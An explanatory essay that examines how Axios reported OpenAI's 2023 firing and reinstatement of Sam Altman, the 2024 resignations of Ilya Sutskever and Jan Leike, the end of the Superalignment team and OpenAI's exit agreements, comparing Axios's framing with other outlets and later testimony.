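# How Axios reported OpenAI's leadership crises and safety departures

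## OpenAI's structure and Axios's way of reporting

Axios is an American news website known for very short articles, mostly on politics, business and technology. OpenAI is the artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within days. Six months later, the two leaders of a prominent OpenAI safety team resigned, and a dispute broke out over the contracts the company had asked departing staff to sign. Axios covered all of these events and was the first to report several of the facts. Judging its coverage requires knowing who held power at OpenAI, and which parts of an Axios story are fact and which are the writer's interpretation.

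### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI loosely means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. OpenAI's charter defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, but a nonprofit has no shares to sell. That March OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. First-round investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors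 could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors could not, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, published in Fortune three days after the firing. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, more than anyone else, but had no seat on the board. It had only indirect leverage, because it supplied the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on and could in principle withhold it. The board was free to fire Altman without consulting anyone, and it did not consult Microsoft, despite depending on it.

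The day after the firing, Axios listed the six directors in an explainer, *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing*. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the company's chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had been larger earlier in the year. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board, left in March, and the former congressman Will Hurd left to run for president. A majority of the six directors was four, so removing Altman against his and Brockman's wishes required all four of the others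 to agree.

This arrangement changed in October 2025, when the company replaced the capped returns with ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the business after the change and Microsoft roughly 27%. The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them.

### The safety team and the exit contracts

In July 2023, a little over four months before the firing, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, a research group led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Sutskever and Leike explained their reasoning in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Developers were training models to behave well by having people judge the models' answers, but people cannot reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. The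 team was therefore to work on aligning superintelligence, a much higher level of ability than AGI. Sutskever and Leike thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

Their plan was to build a roughly human-level AI researcher and have it do much of the alignment work. To get there, they planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model, and deliberately train some models to misbehave to see whether the tests would catch them.

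OpenAI gave the team the goal of solving the core technical problems in four years, though the company acknowledged that it might fail. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means processing power. This is often shortened to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, but the promise covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. As OpenAI bought more chips, the team's share of the total would have shrunk even if the company had kept its promise.

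The schedule for providing the computing power was also vague. One source told Fortune's AI editor that the team never learned whether it could expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. The resulting article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), drew on about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who agreed that it never received anything close to the promised amount. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

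The dispute over exit contracts involved the equity that OpenAI, like many technology companies, gave staff on top of salary. Equity normally means shares, but OpenAI's employees got "profit participation units", which are claims on the for-profit subsidiary's future profits, as Sherwood News explained in *OpenAI isn’t selling equity*. Employees earn such stakes over time, and vested equity is the part they have already earned. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a contract called an exit agreement. A nondisparagement clause forbids the signer to criticise the company.

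OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement for departing employees was unusually harsh. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Departing employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars. Altman later said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

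Under these contracts, a former employee who spoke about Altman on the record in 2023 might have risked a great deal of money. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both.

### Axios and its writers

Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz founded Axios in 2016 after leaving Politico, the Washington news site that VandeHei and Allen had helped start a decade earlier. They bet that impatient readers would take to short newsletters, according to CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). In August 2022 Cox Enterprises, a family-owned company that started in local newspapers, agreed to buy Axios at a valuation of $525 million. Cox took control of the board, but Axios (2022) reported that its own managers would still control editorial direction. At the time, Axios earned most of its revenue from large companies' brand advertising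 and aimed its newsletters at professionals. OpenAI has funded some of Axios's local newsletters since 2025.

Several Axios writers covered OpenAI. Axios's staff pages list Ina Fried as chief technology correspondent and author of the daily newsletter AI+, and Scott Rosenberg as managing editor of technology. Dan Primack is a business editor who writes Pro Rata, a daily newsletter about venture capital and mergers. Felix Salmon was chief financial correspondent and wrote the weekend edition of Axios Markets; he left in May 2025 and later joined Bloomberg, according to Roush (2025), in *Bloomberg hires Salmon as senior writer*. Primack and Salmon covered OpenAI as finance writers, for whom the natural questions about a boardroom fight concern investors and control. VandeHei, the chief executive, and Allen also write about AI in a joint column. Madison Mills has since joined Fried and the policy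 reporters Ashley Gold and Maria Curi in covering AI, according to Talking Biz News, in *Mills to cover AI for Axios*.

Axios has no opinion page. *Our promises to you* (Axios, 2021) promised that it would never start one and that every item would be produced "to inform, analyze and explain". Four years later, VandeHei explained that readers find it confusing to have to distinguish opinion from news when both come from the same institution. In *Axios coverage in Trump era*, VandeHei (2025) said Axios would cover every subject, including AI, "clinically and unemotionally, like a doctor".

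But Axios also promises analysis, and with no separate page for it, the analysis has to go into the news stories and newsletters. VandeHei's own piece, for example, is a first-person column arguing that the White House was wrong to shut out Associated Press reporters. Many newspapers would have printed it on the opinion page.

### The labels

Axios calls its house style Smart Brevity, and VandeHei says every new writer and editor goes through a "boot camp" to learn it. A typical story opens with a headline, a picture and a sentence or two of news. Short paragraphs and bullets follow, many starting with a stock phrase in bold, such as "Why it matters" or "The bottom line". The trade site Journalism.co.uk, in *How Axios is reinventing text journalism with smart brevity*, cites Axios's finding that readers spend an average of 26 seconds on an article. Axios aims to fit the headline, the picture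 and the first bold phrase on one phone screen.

Axios calls these phrases "Axioms". Axios HQ, a software business that Axios spun off when Cox bought the newsroom, has published a glossary of them, *Axioms cut read time and boost comprehension*. It is advice for people writing office email, so it is only a rough guide to what Axios's reporters do.

Critics have long complained about Axios's format. Lyz Lenz wrote in CJR in 2018 that its bold signposts flattened nuance "in favor of sounding smart at a cocktail party". Her best example was an item about Americans who grew up during the financial crisis. Under "The bottom line", Axios attributed the rise of services like Uber and Airbnb to young people's money worries and the arrival of the iPhone. Lenz objected that the item left out low pay, debt and the cost of housing. Her example is fair, because Axios put a contestable explanation where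 a hurried reader looks for the conclusion.

### The first report of the firing

Axios's first story on 17 November 2023, *Sam Altman ousted as CEO of ChatGPT parent OpenAI in surprise move*, opens with the news that Altman would leave, without a label such as "Why it matters". Axios called it a surprise move "suggesting he was fired" for not being "consistently candid" with the board. OpenAI had announced that Altman "will depart" without using the word "fired", so Axios made that inference itself, and it was correct.

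Under "Why it matters", Axios notes that Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and had led it since 2019, and that the company had launched ChatGPT and set off an AI boom. "The latest" covers Brockman, who quit hours after OpenAI had said that he would step down as chairman but stay on as president. Axios added that news and a comment from Microsoft after publication, and disclosed both changes in an editor's note. "What's next" introduces Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, with two lines on her career. "Catch up quick" covers the 2019 restructuring, the 100-fold cap and the alliance with Microsoft. Under "What they're saying", Axios reports that OpenAI declined to add to its statement, that Microsoft said it remained committed to Murati and her team, and that Altman posted that his time at the company had been "transformative".

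The story ends there, without a "Between the lines" or "The bottom line" section. Axios does not say whether the board was right or what lay behind the complaint about candour. That was sensible, since the story was only a few hours old and the company would not elaborate.

The writer still had to choose what to include, and comparing the article with OpenAI's own announcement shows those choices. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, that the board had lost confidence in him, and that the nonprofit governed everything OpenAI did. It also named the four remaining directors. Axios kept the words about candour and left out the rest. Readers would have learned who Altman was and why he was famous, but not who had fired him or that the board was responsible for supervising him. "Why it matters" could just as easily have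 been about a nonprofit board using its power over one of the most important companies in technology.

Axios published two more stories by the evening of the next day. *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* reproduced Brockman's account of the firing in full. The other was the explainer that listed the directors. Together with the first report, they give a fair idea of how Axios uses its labels on a breaking story.

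| Label | Purpose, according to Axios HQ | Use in the three stories |
|---|---|---|
| Why it matters | Context on how the news affects the reader | Altman's importance; OpenAI's silence since the announcement |
| What's next | The next step | Murati's appointment |
| The big picture | A broad or growing trend | A reported fact in one story, an explanation of the firing in another |
| Between the lines | Insight and analysis | The split on the board and its cause |
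| Our thought bubble | Not listed | Primack's view of OpenAI's structure, under his name |
| Yes, but | A qualification or counterpoint | Not used |
| The bottom line | A clear closing point | Not used |

Axios usually puts its judgements under "Between the lines", "The bottom line" and "Our thought bubble", and often under "The big picture". Its judgement is less obvious under "Why it matters", where every statement can be true, but Axios still conveys what sort of event this is by choosing which statements to include. "The latest", "Catch up quick" and "What they're saying" mostly contain facts and quotations.

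Axios's labels are only a rough guide to the kind of statement that follows. In the story built on Brockman's account, "The big picture" introduces reporting from an unnamed person familiar with the situation about how little notice Microsoft had received. In the explainer, the same label introduces a theory that the board's unusual structure "led to" the firing.

The explainer also shows how the format can give a confident claim more prominence than a hedged version of it. Under the bold label "Between the lines", Axios cited Bloomberg for the view that the directors "appeared to have split", then stated that the divisions "stemmed from" disagreements over how fast Altman was commercialising AI. Further down, in an ordinary paragraph under the question of why the board had fired him, Axios wrote that the full story was not clear and that the conflict only "appears to lie" in those disagreements.

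## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023 to March 2024

### What Axios learned for itself

Within a day of the firing, Axios reported that Microsoft had learned of it only a minute before the public did. Axios called Microsoft "blindsided" in the headline of *Microsoft is a key investor in OpenAI* (2023). In its story based on Brockman's account, Axios attributed the claim about the minute's notice to one person "familiar with the situation". Later versions omitted this source. *What we know on Sam Altman's shock exit* (2023), an explainer from 18 November, stated the claim as fact, and *OpenAI chaos*, a timeline, credited it to Axios.

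Axios's figure for how much notice Microsoft had was probably wrong. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site that follows Microsoft closely, independently confirmed at the time that the company had learned shortly before the announcement. But in December The New Yorker reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had 20 minutes' notice, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, the biggest OpenAI investor, was blindsided* (Singh, 2023). GeekWire later found, in exhibits from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, that Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon. GeekWire reported that the public announcement followed immediately, but Brockman placed it nearer 12:23, so Nadella could have had anywhere from ten to almost forty minutes' notice. Axios's source may have meant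 other people at Microsoft. Axios was right on the larger point that the board had not consulted OpenAI's biggest investor.

On Saturday 18 November Axios obtained a memo to staff from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. The Washington Post also obtained it. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* printed it in full. Lightcap said "definitively" that the board had not fired Altman over malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called the firing a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board."

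Lightcap was an executive with no seat on the board. He wrote that the firing "took us all by surprise" and that he and his colleagues had since spoken to the directors several times to find out their reasons. At best, then, he was relaying what directors had told him that morning or the night before, in a message meant to calm a frightened workforce. Axios printed the whole memo, so a careful reader could work out that his account was secondhand. But Axios did not point this out, and its headline mentioned only the denial of malfeasance.

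On 21 November, Axios published *What OpenAI's board was thinking*, which relied on one unnamed person familiar with the board's thinking, who may or may not have been a director. This person said that most of the directors had gradually come to doubt that Altman was being fully candid with them, and that neither a single incident nor a recent leap in AI capability had led to the firing. By this account, the directors saw the safe development of increasingly capable AI as their main job, and felt they could not do it if they could not trust what he told them. They had expected a campaign to bring him back, but not that nearly all the staff would join it.

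After OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November, he and Murati gave Axios a telephone interview, which it published as *Altman*. Both said that neither safety concerns nor a research breakthrough had set off the fight. Axios put their denial under "Between the lines", a label it normally uses for analysis, though it came from the man the board had fired and the executive who had briefly replaced him. Altman also said of his firing, "I'd like to understand it better", so he was poorly placed to rule out causes.

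### Five explanations in four days

Axios began interpreting the firing before it had a source on the board's side. On 18 November, in *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing*, Scott Rosenberg traced it to a "deep cultural rift" between researchers who feared advanced AI and entrepreneurs who wanted to sell it. Rosenberg wrote only that Sutskever "may have persuaded" the three outside directors that Altman was moving too fast. The account of a split board came from Bloomberg. Axios's other explainer that day credited the technology journalist Kara Swisher and unspecified "media reports" for much the same story.

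There was some evidence for this view. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, an issue of the technology newsletter Platformer, reported that Sutskever told a staff meeting that removing Altman had been necessary to make sure OpenAI "builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", and that some employees took this as a reference to speed. But an Axios writer had already noted, in a "thought bubble" in the explainer, that OpenAI had created its for-profit arm to attract investors, so it was unclear why an aggressive business strategy would have surprised the directors.

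Lightcap's memo, which Axios published the same day, was also evidence against the culture clash explanation, because he ruled out both business and safety practices as reasons for the firing. The next evening Emmett Shear, the co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, became interim chief executive. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning had been "completely different".

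Even so, Axios grew more confident. *How tensions over profitability at OpenAI turned into a full-blown crisis*, published on 20 November, said that the board had fired Altman "over" the rift, and cited Rosenberg's article. Rosenberg had offered the rift only as a likely explanation, and Axios cited no new source for calling it the cause. Axios also quoted Shear's remark that he would not have taken the job unless the board supported selling OpenAI's models, but left out his denial about safety.

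The rest of that article was more useful. Axios explained that the nonprofit wanted to do research and release few products, while the subsidiary needed products to sell. It said the board, the managers, the employees and the outside investors each had power and different interests. The employees had been looking forward to selling some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

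VandeHei and Allen made the most sweeping claim in their 21 November column, *Behind the Curtain* (2023), which called OpenAI a "battlefield between ethical true believers, who control the board", and "profit-and-progress activators like Altman". They named no source for this, and used the firing to illustrate their main argument, that competition makes it impossible to restrain AI. D'Angelo, one of the four who voted to fire Altman, does not fit neatly among the "true believers", because he ran a technology company and kept his board seat when Altman returned. On the same day, Axios cited a source who said the board's reasons were "more personal" than a clash over the pace of development.

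The accounts of a culture clash, a conflict between nonprofit and profit, and a battle of believers against activators all attribute the firing to a disagreement between Altman and the directors about where to take AI. The memo and the unnamed source both pointed to a broken relationship instead. The memo described a breakdown in communication, which can be nobody's fault, while the source said the board no longer believed Altman, which implies an accusation against him.

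The two ideas are partly compatible. A board whose job is to keep AI safe has more reason than most to care whether the chief executive tells it the truth, and that was what Axios's source described. The directors would have needed that honesty whether or not they disagreed with Altman about any product. A cultural rift may have been in the background, but this account does not support the claim that they fired him for going too fast.

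### How other outlets explained it

The Washington Post rejected the ideological explanation in a 22 November story, which Gulf News reprinted as *Sam Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*. The Post's source, a person familiar with the board's proceedings, said the directors had voted out of concern that Altman was avoiding any check on his power, one sign being that he would not consider a board unless it heavily favored him. Like Axios's source a day earlier, this person said there had been no single catalyst. The two sources may be the same person, in which case the agreement between the outlets adds little evidence.

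The Post did more than Axios to check whether the complaint fitted Altman's past. Three people told it that Altman's mentor, Paul Graham, had removed him as head of the startup incubator Y Combinator over worries that he put his own interests first. The Post also quoted a public post in which Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that Altman had lied to him on various occasions. According to The Daily Beast, the Post reported in December that senior employees had complained to the board of "psychological abuse". An extract from The New Yorker's article that month, published by OODA Loop, quoted a person familiar with the board's discussions as saying, "They felt Sam had lied."

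Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, writing in The Atlantic, came closest to Rosenberg's view. They argued that the launch of ChatGPT had widened existing ideological rifts inside OpenAI, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). One of their sources said that after the launch the company could no longer present itself as an idealistic research lab, because it had customers to serve. This history is plausible and drew on people who knew the company, but the existence of factions does not show why four directors voted as they did.

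Reuters reported the most dramatic theory about the firing. In *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), two unnamed people said that several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was an algorithm called Q*, which reportedly enabled a model to do basic mathematics unaided. Reuters had not seen the letter, which its sources described as one item on a longer list of grievances. Columbia Journalism Review noted that a number of other sources soon disputed that Q* was a great leap or had anything to do with the firing. Axios's source had already denied that a breakthrough caused the firing, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, later denied it as well.

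The New York Times and other outlets reported that Altman and Toner had quarreled over an academic paper she co-wrote. Altman reportedly told her that it was too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, and then allegedly tried to get her off the board. Columbia Journalism Review largely read the quarrel as one more fight between caution and speed. Toner's own account, which came out in May 2024, focused on lying. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quoted her as saying that Altman lied to other directors to push her out. She said the directors were by then "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him, so the episode added to a case they had started to build.

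### How Altman got back

Axios explained Altman's return better than his firing. *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), published on 22 November, identified the staff's open letter of Monday, 20 November, as the key moment. By the end of that day, more than 700 employees, almost the entire company, had signed the letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever. Axios reasoned that the board could hardly prevail if everyone left.

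Those who signed did not necessarily have confidence in Altman, however. According to Quartz, Toner later said that employees also revolted because they stood to make a lot of money from the coming share sale and feared that Altman would retaliate against anyone who opposed him. Toner had lost this fight and is not a neutral witness. But *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever has since testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. The account of four power centres fits this episode well, because employees and investors had strong financial reasons to undo the directors' decision, whatever led to it.

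The letter also worked because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. Axios's Dan Primack thought there was a decent chance that Microsoft's new research lab for Altman was a ruse to force OpenAI to rehire him. The court exhibits suggest Primack was about half right. Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary over the weekend and estimated that taking in OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, so the offer seems to have been serious. But Nadella testified that hiring Altman was "definitely not my preferred thing". His biggest fear was that the staff would go to a competitor.

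Text messages among the exhibits show that Nadella and Scott also vetted candidates for OpenAI's next board and told Altman whom they would not accept. GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto". Readers in 2023 learned only the formal result, which Axios reported in *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, D'Angelo and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers were directors, and Microsoft got a non-voting seat.

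### The WilmerHale review

Altman stayed off the board during an investigation by WilmerHale, an outside law firm that a special committee of the new board had hired in December. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. The firm also found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded that they had been within their rights to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

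OpenAI never released the full report, and it published the summary together with its new directors' declaration of full confidence in Altman. That is a good reason to be wary of the passages that favour him. But WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which said he had not been candid, accurately described its reasons for firing him.

Axios's news story, *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024), reported that Altman was rejoining the board with three new outside directors. An accompanying analysis, *AI's destiny*, conceded that "it really was all about a breakdown in trust" and rightly complained that the public still had little idea what had happened. But its list of the causes that WilmerHale's lawyers had ruled out omitted the pace of development, the one most relevant to Axios's own culture-clash story. Further down, Axios wrote that the old board "got canned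 for questioning" Altman's strategy, reviving the explanation WilmerHale had just rejected.

The analysis was effectively an opinion piece. Under "Why it matters", Axios stated that rich men and markets would shape AI, and under "The bottom line" it argued that people manage dangerous technology better when governments and scientists are in charge. Those views are defensible, but Axios had promised its readers that it would never have an opinion section.

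### What the directors and executives said later

That May, Toner gave the fullest public account from a director. She told a podcast that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said all four directors who fired him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. As one example, she said the board had learned on Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

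Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, repeated this in depositions for Musk's case, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. The Atlantic had treated the launch as the moment when OpenAI's factions split, but these two directors also saw it as a clear case of management failing to inform the board.

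In her video testimony, Toner again said there had been "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. This closely matches what Axios's unnamed source said on 21 November 2023 and supports the Washington Post's emphasis on checks on his power. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying", and he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing. Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her and others, though she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors to justify themselves better, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported.

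None of these witnesses is impartial. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case, and Altman told the jury he was honest and trustworthy. Still, Sutskever and Murati both ended up backing Altman's return in 2023, so it is hard to dismiss their evidence as resentment from people who had wanted him gone.

Some of this evidence concerns what Altman told the board about safety. In winter 2022 he told the directors that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. Toner later found out that it had approved only one. This account comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes a similar but broader worry from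 the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, which reported that some directors had read the staff's memos about Altman as proof that he could not be trusted with a job on which humanity's future might depend. Even a director who had no objection to the GPT-4 enhancements could have concluded from the committee episode that the board had no reliable way of knowing what OpenAI had checked.

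## The departures and exit agreements of May and June 2024

### Two resignations

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI unveiled its GPT-4o model, Sutskever announced on X that he was leaving after almost a decade. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever to exit firm* (2024) appeared the same day, but it was not a scoop, because Sutskever, Altman and Brockman had all posted statements. The blogger thezvi reproduced them in full in *OpenAI*. Sutskever praised the company's leaders and said he was confident they would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Hours later Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, posted only "I resigned."

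By the next morning, other outlets were asking what the exits meant. Moon (2024), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster*, a digest for Semafor, took Sutskever's departure as a sign of Altman's control over the company. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, asked whether the safety team was gradually being "hollowed out". At least seven people working on AGI safety had left since November, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which drew on reporting by Vox. OpenAI had fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April over alleged leaks. Vox's sources said safety-minded staff had gradually stopped trusting Altman, much as the old board had.

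### The end of the Superalignment team

Leike explained his departure in a thread on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes short of computing power. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. Wired and other outlets confirmed the same day that OpenAI had disbanded the team, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

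*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024) combined Leike's thread with the company's explanation. It included Altman's short reply, that Leike was right and there was "a lot more to do", under the heading "The other side". On Saturday, Axios added a longer response that Brockman had posted for himself and Altman, and disclosed the change in an editor's note.

Axios added a comparison with Google and Meta, which had also dispersed the members of safety and responsibility teams. According to Axios, these companies argued that such work should happen throughout the organization, and critics replied that a dedicated team is better placed to get resources and a say in decisions.

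Axios also reported, without comment, OpenAI's statement that the reorganisation had begun "weeks ago". The statement deserved a follow-up question because, if it was true, OpenAI had started to break up the team before its leaders resigned, and the breakup may have helped drive them out. Kahn later reported that the company told the remaining members about the disbanding only after Leike had gone, though managers could have made the decision earlier and kept it quiet.

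Axios closed the story with a judgement it did not attribute to anyone. Under "The bottom line", it wrote that companies and leaders who wanted to slow AI down because they foresaw existential dangers were "in retreat across the AI industry", and that those who believed in "flooring the pedal" were in charge.

This description of OpenAI was close to the truth. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had all lost their board seats after firing Altman, and now the company's most prominent safety team was gone too. But Axios treated people who wanted far more safety research and people who wanted a slower pace as one camp, though someone can want the first without the second. Leike wanted OpenAI to spend more of its effort on security, monitoring and alignment, but he had not asked it to slow down. He told his former colleagues that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

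Axios had stronger evidence about who was in charge than about a general retreat by safety researchers. Its evidence for the rest of the industry was thin, consisting of reorganisations at two other companies. Leike soon joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission", and Fortune (2024) suggested that distrust of Altman might be helping rivals like Anthropic recruit researchers, so safety researchers with a choice of employers were not simply in retreat. Still, Anthropic was building advanced models of its own, so its success in hiring them does not show that anyone had managed to slow AI down.

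### The leaders' reply and the missing computing power

On Monday 20 May Axios returned to the subject with *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. The story relied on public posts, mainly Leike's thread and the weekend reply from Altman and Brockman, and focused on the reply. Axios quoted Altman and Brockman as saying that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines."

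Altman and Brockman had not answered Leike's most concrete complaint. Their statement covered OpenAI's past safety work, its framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and the need for rigorous testing, but it did not mention the computing power OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team. Thezvi, a harsh critic of the company, thought the statement contained no new information. Axios quoted Leike on the shortage of computing power lower in its story but did not point out that Altman and Brockman had failed to address it.

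Kahn's investigation for Fortune came out the next morning. Kahn's sources said that instead of the promised 20%, the team got a much smaller allocation in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely turned them down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Murati took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

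Kahn also gave a reason for the timing of the exits. Five sources said access to chips got worse after the fight over Altman's firing. Sutskever never returned to work afterward, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to win its arguments over computing power. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start.

Other reporting has supported the finding. TechCrunch separately reported, citing a person from the team, that OpenAI had often refused requests for a fraction of the promised amount. Two years later, according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker put the team's share at only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

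Leike had said in a public thread that there was a problem. Only reporting with inside sources could establish that OpenAI had broken a specific promise, and how. Axios had good sources at the company during the firing, but its May stories on the team's collapse mostly collected what others had already said in public.

### "The last gasp of dissent"

Axios ended its 20 May story with a prediction, under the label "What we're watching". It acknowledged that the departures could indicate a larger divide within OpenAI, but said it was "at least as likely that they represent the last gasp of dissent" over the company's strategy of speed.

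Axios was hedging, and the label made clear that this was a forecast. But the two possibilities do not exclude each other, since a company can be deeply divided until one side leaves. Axios also gave no evidence for ranking the second possibility as high as the first. It did not mention the earlier departures or Vox's explanation of them, published on Friday.

Nor did it mention another Vox story from the same day, which bore directly on how much dissent an outsider could expect to hear.

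### How the exit agreements came out

On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing employees from criticising the company for life. In posts that thezvi collected, Piper explained that the paperwork employees signed on joining gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose their units in the company. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue, so even someone who read the contract closely would have expected nothing worse. Employees learned only on leaving that OpenAI's version also contained the ban and a secrecy clause. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales it organised, which were their only chance to turn the units into cash.

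Piper asked around and found no similar policy at the other leading AI companies, though TikTok had one. OpenAI's secret policy became public partly because Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who quit in April, had refused to sign the exit agreement. He risked losing equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman apologised on Saturday 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he wrote. He said the company had been fixing its paperwork for about a month, and invited worried former employees to contact him.

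His assurance about clawbacks was weaker than it sounded. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody who had refused to sign before Kokotajlo. OpenAI would have had little reason to take anyone's equity if the threat had always got people to sign.

All of this had happened by the time Axios published its 20 May story about the leaders' weekend reassurances, but the story does not mention the agreements. This was a serious omission because the "last gasp" prediction depended on how much dissent remained, and Vox had just reported why outsiders could not tell. If contracts were keeping former employees quiet, their silence was weak evidence that they had no criticisms.

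Axios covered the contracts two days later, on 22 May, in *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat*. Johansson had said that Altman twice asked to use her voice for ChatGPT, and that the company then released a voice much like hers. OpenAI denied having modelled the voice on hers. Axios connected this dispute with the end of the Superalignment team, Leike's complaint and the exit agreements, crediting Vox for the news about the agreements. It then quoted Altman's apology and his claim of ignorance.

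This story, one of Axios's best of the period, recalled that the old board had fired Altman for not being "consistently candid", and reported that a growing number of critics now thought they understood what the directors had meant. For much of November, Axios had explained the firing as a clash over speed, but here it treated honesty as the main issue. Lawfare made a similar connection, arguing that in 2023 people could perhaps still see the boardroom fight as ordinary corporate politics.

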